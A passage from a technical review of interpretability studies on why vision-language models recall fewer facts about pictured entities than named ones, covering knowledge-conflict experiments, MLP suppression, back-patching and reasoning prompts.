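Names might lead to fewer parametric answers because the MLPs always add less at a name than at a picture, or because the false text reduces what they add at the name. To test which, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the false text from the first layer up to a chosen one, while still letting the question attend to it.

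When the subject was given by name, preventing the name from attending to the text moved the margin strongly towards the stored answer. Paraselli and colleagues then repeated the test, but replaced the MLP outputs at the name with those from a normal run, in which the name could attend to the text. This removed most of the shift, so the text affects the answer largely by changing what the MLPs add at the name. The researchers call this suppression.

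Suppression is a better explanation than the possibility that the restored MLP outputs contain the false answer itself. In that case, attention might bring "Tokyo" to the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", for example, and the MLPs there might strengthen it. Switching off those MLPs should then have made the models follow the text less, but it had little effect. The comparison is not exact, because the restoration covers the MLPs in every layer and the windows cover only five.

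When the model was given a picture, blocking attention to the text changed the margin only slightly, and restoring the MLP outputs made little further difference. So the MLPs at the image tokens work much as they would without the false text.

Research on a text-only model suggests the same for subjects identified by name. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) used causal tracing on 50 facts in Llama 2 7B and found that the effect of MLPs at the subject's tokens fell from 0.2 to 0.0375 when the prompt also contained relevant text. The researchers added noise to both the subject and this text, so restoring only the subject's MLPs could not recover an answer that the model had taken from the text. The result therefore shows that these MLPs mattered less when the text was present, but it doesn't show that the text suppressed them.

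### Moving later image states into the first layer

Paraselli and colleagues think the image tokens are not suppressed because they take many layers to resemble text. By the time the model can connect the picture with the name in the false text, the early MLPs have already added the stored facts.

They tested this with back-patching. They ran the model without the false text, recorded the image tokens' states after a layer in the upper half, and copied them into the first layer of a run with the false text. The share of parametric answers fell close to the level for named entities. In Gemma 3 12B, states from around the middle layers were enough, while Ministral 3 8B needed later ones. Almost all the new answers came from the false text, except with states from the last layers, which produced more unrelated answers.

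Nikankin and colleagues tried the same method on ordinary recall from pictures in Gemma 3 12B, and it helped little. If late image states worked like a name once they were in the early layers, they should help the model both recall facts and notice a contradiction. The results may differ because Paraselli and colleagues used only facts the model could already recall from the picture, which left no room for recall to improve.

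Another possibility is that the copied states are a poor input for the early MLPs. The model would then fail to retrieve the stored fact and would answer from the text, whether or not it had connected the picture with the name. Running the same patch without the false text would test this. If the model still gives the true country, the patch has not damaged recall.

### Replacing the name in the false text with a picture

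In a further test on celebrities and buildings, the false text referred to a picture. For example, the prompt showed the Eiffel Tower without naming it and stated that "the entity pictured" is in Tokyo. Parametric answers became more common when the question named the entity and less common when it showed the same picture again. The decrease was smaller when the question showed a different picture of the same entity.

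This is the strongest evidence that suppression depends on a match between the entity in the false text and the entity in the question. Repeating the picture should not have made models follow the text if they simply relied more on memory whenever a question contained an image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, switching off early MLPs also had the opposite of its earlier effect, with a large shift for names and little for pictures. In Ministral 3 8B, it shifted both towards the false text, so suppression there seems incomplete.

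Two copies of the same picture can match even if the model has not identified the entity, because their image tokens start out the same. A different picture of the same entity is therefore a better test of whether the model has an early representation of the entity itself. The effect is weaker with a different picture, which suggests that the early representation still depends partly on the particular photograph.

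In Gemma 3 27B, suppression can also work between a name and a picture. Switching off the model's MLPs moved the margin much less than in the smaller models, and blocking attention to the false text moved the margin towards the stored answer for both names and pictures. It is not known why the 27-billion-parameter model can do this and the 12-billion-parameter one cannot.

### Asking the model to reason first

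Paraselli and colleagues also asked the models to name the entity, write a few sentences of reasoning about both the text and their own knowledge, and then answer. The prompt included two worked examples, one with an answer from the text and one with an answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of parametric answers.

| Model | Named, direct | Named, with reasoning | Shown, direct | Shown, with reasoning |
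|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.43 | 15.34 | 35.56 | 42.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.47 | 15.17 | 31.68 | 31.12 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 32.05 | 2.50 | 62.02 | 33.14 |

With reasoning, the difference between names and pictures grew from 24 to 27 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It stayed at about 30 points in Ministral 3 8B, although that model followed the text more often for both names and pictures. In Gemma 3 12B, the difference narrowed from 27 to 16 points, but only because parametric answers became more common for named entities.

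If the models relied on memory only because they identified the entity too late, writing its name before answering should have removed most of the difference. The results fit better with the idea that stored facts remain available at the image tokens, where the model can still read them while it writes the answer. However, the prompt told the models to consider their own knowledge, so the results partly reflect how each model weighs memory and the context after comparing them.

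### Why the same models look fast in one study and slow in another

To support their claim that models are slow to identify pictured entities, Paraselli and colleagues cite Venhoff and colleagues, who found late identification only in LLaVA models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the three models that Paraselli and colleagues examined most closely, probes could decode the class of a pictured object from the early layers. Paraselli and colleagues also cite *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which found that image tokens came to resemble text only around layer 18 of 26. But that result came from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, whose weights the researchers froze while training only a projector.

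Both studies found that early layers at the image tokens affect factual answers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They disagree about whether the models have identified the entity by those layers, and several differences in measurement could explain the disagreement.

One difference is that the probes distinguished 50 classes of object, while the conflict study used individual people, buildings and artworks. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of concept in Gemma 3 4B. They took the model's vector for a word at one layer and optimised an image so that its tokens matched that vector at the same layer. If GPT-5 could recognise the concept in the image, given a hint about its category, then text and image must have had something in common at that layer. For images made at layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than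 half of the animals but almost none of the ten famous people.

A model could therefore connect a picture of a dog with the word "dog" in the first layer, but need more layers to connect a face with a name. The evidence that faces need more layers is weak, because the method failed for famous people at every layer tested, including late ones, where Gemma can presumably identify some of them. It may have failed because recognisable faces are difficult to create.

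The studies also looked at different token positions. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the states at the question's tokens, which come after the image, whereas suppression has to happen at the image tokens, before or while the early MLPs act on them. Information that a probe can find at the question's tokens does not help if the model cannot use it at the image tokens to find the matching name in the false text.

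A probe can also learn any pattern that separates the classes, even one unlike text. Connecting a picture with a name in the prompt probably requires the two to have similar representations. Nikankin and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing image tokens with the tokens of an equivalent text at the same layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the similarity was high through most of the model but lower in the earliest layers. A probe could therefore detect the class in those layers before the model can match the picture with a name.

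Krojer and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind between early image tokens and early text states in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, another of the seven models. On this explanation, the model is slow to match the picture with the name but may still identify what the picture shows quickly.

### What the conflict results mean for the two accounts

If the early MLPs at the image tokens add stored facts, these models start recalling facts while the picture still matches text poorly. This suggests that identification and recall overlap, as the parallel account describes. The differences between facts also fit this account, since a rough identification may be enough to recall a country or an occupation but not a birth year. By the time the model has identified the exact person, it may also be able to use the false text.

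This pattern has exceptions. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the share of parametric answers about a building's completion year rose from 12.88% when the model was given the building's name to 32.58% when it was given a picture, although architectural style gives only an approximate date. Hints in the pictures would also produce much the same pattern as roughly identifying the subject would.

The sequential account can explain the results too. The model may identify the entity in the first few layers, in a form specific to images, then recall facts about it, and only later match it with the name in the false text. This reading fits the small gaps that Venhoff and colleagues found in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions. Vo and colleagues provide some further support. From the image tokens at layer 1, a linear classifier could already predict fairly well whether a Gemma or Qwen2.5 model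 would recognise the entity, and its score rose by only about two points by layer 8. However, the classifier predicted only whether the model would recognise the entity, not which entity it was.

The weaker effect of a second photograph counts against this reading. If the early layers had fully identified the person, a different photograph should have had almost as strong an effect as the same one. An early state that depends on the photograph looks more like the partial identification that the parallel account predicts. The evidence is not decisive, since a model could also hold the identity in a form that varies between photographs and still use it to recall facts.

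Two more experiments on Gemma 3 12B, both without the false text, would help to separate the accounts. In one, researchers would switch off the early MLPs at the image tokens and ask the model to name a building and give its country. If it can still name the building but not give the country, those MLPs supply facts rather than only helping to recognise the picture. In the other, researchers would replace the image tokens with those of another building at different layers, as Cohen and colleagues did in LLaVA models, to find the layer at which the picture determines the name. Overlap would be the better explanation if that layer came well after the MLPs that supply the country.

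## What changes when the model writes the entity's name first

A model that writes "Robin Williams" before it answers can identify him in one pass and recall his wife in the next. The next pass receives his name as text, so the model can use all its layers for recall.

Extra tokens that don't contain the name cannot have the same effect, because attention at each layer reads only what the layer below computed at earlier positions. If the identity becomes usable at layer 20, later positions can't read it before layer 21, however much filler text the model writes in between. The model has to write the name for later positions to have it from the first layer.

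### Why every account predicts a benefit

In the earlier example with a 32-layer backbone, writing the name raises the recall signal to 32, from 12 on the sequential account and from 22.5 on the parallel account. On both accounts, the improvement equals the signal lost by using a picture, so its size is no better evidence about the order of the two steps than the size of the gap. It also can't distinguish between the two versions of the sequential account.

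Writing the name first would help even if timing were not the problem. A written name has a form that the early MLPs can use, which the image tokens may lack. Models may also pay more attention to text. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take video and audio as well as text. In the last layer, the answer tokens attended far more to text than to video or audio, even when the text was irrelevant to the question. Performance improved by 7.29% across seven models when they first described the video or audio in words and then answered with both the description and the original input. These tasks did not test facts about named entities, but greater attention to text could also make a written name more useful than a recognised face.

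Having the model write the entity's name first can still test whether the loss in factual recall arises within a single forward pass. If the model writes the correct name but then misses a fact that it can recall from a text question, none of these explanations is enough to account for the error.

### Step-by-step prompting on factual questions

Venhoff and colleagues reran their benchmark with a prompt that asked each VLM to describe the picture briefly, identify the entity, summarise background knowledge about it and then derive the answer. The text baselines received a similar prompt without the first two steps. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A negative gap means the VLM did better with the picture than the text baseline did with the name.

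| VLM | Accuracy from picture, direct → with reasoning | Change from picture | Change in text baseline | Gap, direct | Gap, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 23% → 28% | +5 | +5 | 18 | 18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 24% → 30% | +6 | +4 | 17 | 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 19% → 18% | −1 | +5 | 11 | 17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28% → 37% | +9 | +1 | 16 | 8 |
| Pixtral Large | 56% → 71% | +15 | +4 | 12 | 1 |
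| Pixtral 12B | 36% → 48% | +12 | +4 | 5 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% → 43% | +15 | +5 | 2 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53% → 56% | +3 | +3 | −4 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 31% → 40% | +9 | +6 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71% → 77% | +6 | +4 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 73% → 79% | +6 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% → 70% | +7 | +4 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 57% | +11 | +7 | 0 | −4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% → 46% | +6 | +1 | 0 | −5 |

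On average, accuracy rose by 7.8 points with pictures and 3.9 points with names. About half of the improvement with pictures also appears when the model has the name from the start, so late identification can explain at most the other half.

The improvement also does not follow the size of the original gap. Pixtral Large fits the sequential account well, since it lost 12 points with direct answers and only 1 with reasoning. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost no gap to close and still gained 15 points, which put it 8 points above its text baseline. Restoring access to facts should raise a model to its text baseline at most. The description step may have turned visible hints, such as a building's style, into words that the model could reason from. Multimodal training may also have taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B facts or reasoning habits that its original backbone lacks.

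Three of the four LLaVA models, which have the widest gaps, benefited little or not at all. Venhoff and colleagues note that LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses often became less structured, which may have hidden some correct answers. LLaVA-MORE's result is more puzzling. The model and its backbone both gained 5 points, so the gap stayed at 18. The benchmark includes only entities that the model can name, and on PopVQA the same model recalls far more facts from names than from pictures, so writing each name correctly and then using it should have closed much of the gap. The model may have left out the name, written a different one than in the recognition test, or failed to use its own reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues do not report how many responses contain the correct name, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

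### Reasoning also helps when the question names the entity

The prompt asks for background knowledge as well as a name, and background knowledge alone can help a model recall a fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only factual questions on three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Most questions named an entity and required a single fact about it. Reasoning improved recall in all three models, and the improvement was no greater for questions that required several steps.

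The researchers found two reasons why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions and 55.4% on another, up from 20.6% and 45.7% without reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length itself matters. The second is that related facts make the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

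The second cause probably matters more for the VLM results, because three or four sentences allow little extra computation but can include many related facts. If a model writes "This is Robin Williams, an American actor and comedian who lived in California," those facts may help it recall his wife.

Subtracting the improvement in the text baseline only partly corrects for this effect. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it given the passage leading up to it, and then asked about it in other ways. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. It helped most with facts that were hard to recall, such as those about obscure entities. If a picture makes a fact harder to recall, background knowledge may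 help more with pictures than with names, even if naming the entity adds nothing.

To isolate the effect of naming, researchers could compare four kinds of response to the same picture: an immediate answer, the name followed by the answer, filler of the same length followed by the answer, and background facts without the name. If late identification causes the loss, the name alone should recover most of it and the filler very little. Paraselli and colleagues found that reasoning with the name did not reliably close the gap under conflicting context, but they also asked the models to consider their own knowledge, so they did not test naming alone.

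### Which failures disappear once the question names the entity

Vo and colleagues sorted the failures of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with three tests in a fixed order:

1. Does the model recognise the entity? It must say yes when asked whether the picture shows, for example, Tom Cruise, and no to three other people.
2. If so, does it answer the factual question correctly from the picture?
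3. If not, does it answer correctly when the question also names the entity, with the picture still present?

The test set consisted of the filtered PopVQA questions and 2,116 questions about plants and animals. The table gives the range across the four models as a share of all questions.

| Outcome | PopVQA | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model does not recognise the entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
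| Correct answer only once the question names the entity | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Wrong answer with or without the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

In the remaining cases, the models answered correctly from the picture. These cases made up at most 34.9% of the PopVQA questions (in Gemma) and at most 20.8% of the others (in Llama). On PopVQA, naming the entity corrected 28% to 36% of the failures that remained after the models had recognized it. Facts that the models missed with both the picture and the name were about twice as common as facts they could recall only from the name.

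Some of the repaired failures may be failures of identification rather than recall, because confirming a name is easier than producing one. In one example, a model placed a moth's native range on the East Coast of North America, then confirmed that the picture showed a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. It may have identified the species from the picture but failed to recall its range, or it may have recognised the species only when given the name. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the recognition test with an identification too vague to answer the factual question.

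The sorting also counts changes in only one direction. A question that the model answers correctly from the picture but would miss with the name counts as a success, and it does not offset the questions where the name helped. If small changes in wording turn some uncertain answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, some of the newly right answers will look like facts that the name made accessible. This may partly explain why Gemma 3 12B looks worse here than in the benchmark of Venhoff and colleagues, where it had no gap. Of the PopVQA facts that Gemma could give either from the picture or after the name was added, it missed 29 to 38% from the picture.

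When a model answers wrongly with the name, the fact may still be in its weights. Calderon and colleagues found that even Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, which had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning. Some cases in the largest group in the table may therefore also be failures of recall, but unrelated to the picture.

Vo and colleagues also tried a repair that comes close to isolating the effect of naming. They asked the VLM to name the entity, had GPT-5 put that name into the question without adding any facts, and asked again. A classifier chose between this repair and others, such as supplying relevant facts. Together, the repairs raised accuracy on PopVQA by 31 to 34 points. Supplying facts usually contributed the most, but restating the name also helped. Using the VLM's internal states before it answered, the classifier could barely predict which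 failures a name would fix, scoring 53.5 on average compared with 49.8 for random guessing.

### Reasoning models that name the wrong entity

Newer VLMs often reason at length before answering, so they can write the name without special instructions. Min and colleagues tested four such models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) on 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a set of factual questions about pictured entities. They used GPT-6 Luna to judge, from the reasoning behind each wrong answer, which entity the model had settled on. In 76.3% of the errors, the model had settled on the wrong entity. When the researchers replaced the picture with the correct name, the models answered 84.9% of these questions correctly.

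Misidentifications that the correct name fixes therefore make up about 65% of all errors. The name helps in these cases because it is correct, not because it comes early. A model that writes "Robin Williams" under a picture of Billy Crystal has all its layers available for recall, but will recall facts about the wrong man. Late identification within a single pass is also unlikely to explain errors where the reasoning names the right entity. The name is already in the text, so the model probably lacks the fact or has trouble recalling it in any form.

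The model does not always need an exact name to answer correctly, however. On the same ViQuAE pictures, Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of the factual questions correctly but named only 41.6% of the entities when asked to. So in at least 14% of all cases, it gave the right fact but failed the separate naming question. The parallel account would predict this if a rough identification is enough for some facts. But the wording of the factual question may also help the model identify the entity or guess the answer, and the researchers did not run a control with blank pictures.

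Min and colleagues then examined what helps a reasoning model find the right name. They took questions that a model answered correctly in some attempts but not others, chose a failed attempt, and inserted a sentence just before the model proposed its first candidate. The sentence either described the picture in general terms or gave a clue, a visible detail that points to one entity. In an aerial photograph of a campus, for example, the clue is that the large white dome is the Carrier Dome, which belongs to Syracuse University. The model then continued its reasoning from that point eight times.

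| Inserted sentence | Before the first candidate | After the first candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Clue | +13.3 points | +7.2 points |
| General description | +2.1 points | −0.7 points |

The figures are changes in naming accuracy relative to inserting nothing. The researchers kept only clues from which GPT-6 Luna could name the entity without seeing the picture, so the experiment shows that the models can use a good clue, but not that they would find one on their own. It also suggests that the brief description in Venhoff and colleagues' prompt did little to improve identification.

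Training gave a smaller but more realistic improvement. Min and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B only to name entities, with an extra reward for mentioning clues. Accuracy on factual questions rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training included no such questions. Without the extra reward, the gains were 1.4 and 0.7 points. Better identification leads to somewhat better factual answers, as expected under any account.

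### Why the two sets of percentages are not comparable

The 76.3% and the 14.4–21.0% have different denominators and come from different tests, so they do not show that identification has replaced recall as the main problem.

| | Vo and colleagues | Min and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages are shares of | All questions, including correct answers | Wrong answers (76.3%) and misidentifications (84.9%) |
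| Test of recognition | Confirming the right name and rejecting three others | The entity named in the model's reasoning |
| How researchers supply the name | In the question, with the picture still present | In place of the picture |
| Questions | PopVQA without questions that models could guess, plus plants and animals | ViQuAE |

Using the same denominator narrows the difference but does not remove it. Gemma 3 12B answered 65.1% of the PopVQA questions incorrectly, so recognition failures account for at most 35% of its errors, still far below 76.3%. The recognition tests also differ, since a model that can confirm Robin Williams's name but not produce it counts as recognising him in one study and would probably count as misidentifying him in the other. Running both tests on the same model and questions, with reasoning on and off, would show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

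### Whether models simply reason less about pictures

A rival explanation is that models write less reasoning when the input is an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as text and as images of that text. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93.6% with text to 30.7% with images. After the researchers trained it to produce its own text-based reasoning when given the image, accuracy rose to 92.7%.

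This explains much of the loss in multi-step arithmetic, but recall of facts depends less on written steps. Calculation mistakes rose from 11.1% of errors with text to 16.7% with images, while the share of conceptual and factual errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that images do not impair the model's knowledge. However, the figures are shares of a sample of errors, so if a model makes more errors in total, a constant share still means more factual errors.

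The results apply only loosely to pictured entities, because a model shown an image of the words "Robin Williams" has to read his name but not recognise his face. Shorter reasoning cannot explain the gap in Venhoff and colleagues' direct-answer test, which limited answers to one to five words for both pictures and names. Shorter reasoning could explain why some VLMs gained little from step-by-step prompting, if they wrote less than the prompt asked for.

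It also matters whether the model continues from its own text or receives that text in a new question. When Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B transcribe a mathematics problem and solve it in the same response, accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 94.8% when they gave it the transcription as a new text question. Other models scored zero in the single response, so many of these failures may come from not following the two-part instruction. A VLM might similarly recall a fact more reliably when given its own identification in a new question than when it writes the name and continues. LLaVA-MORE would be a good model for testing this because its gap did not narrow with reasoning.
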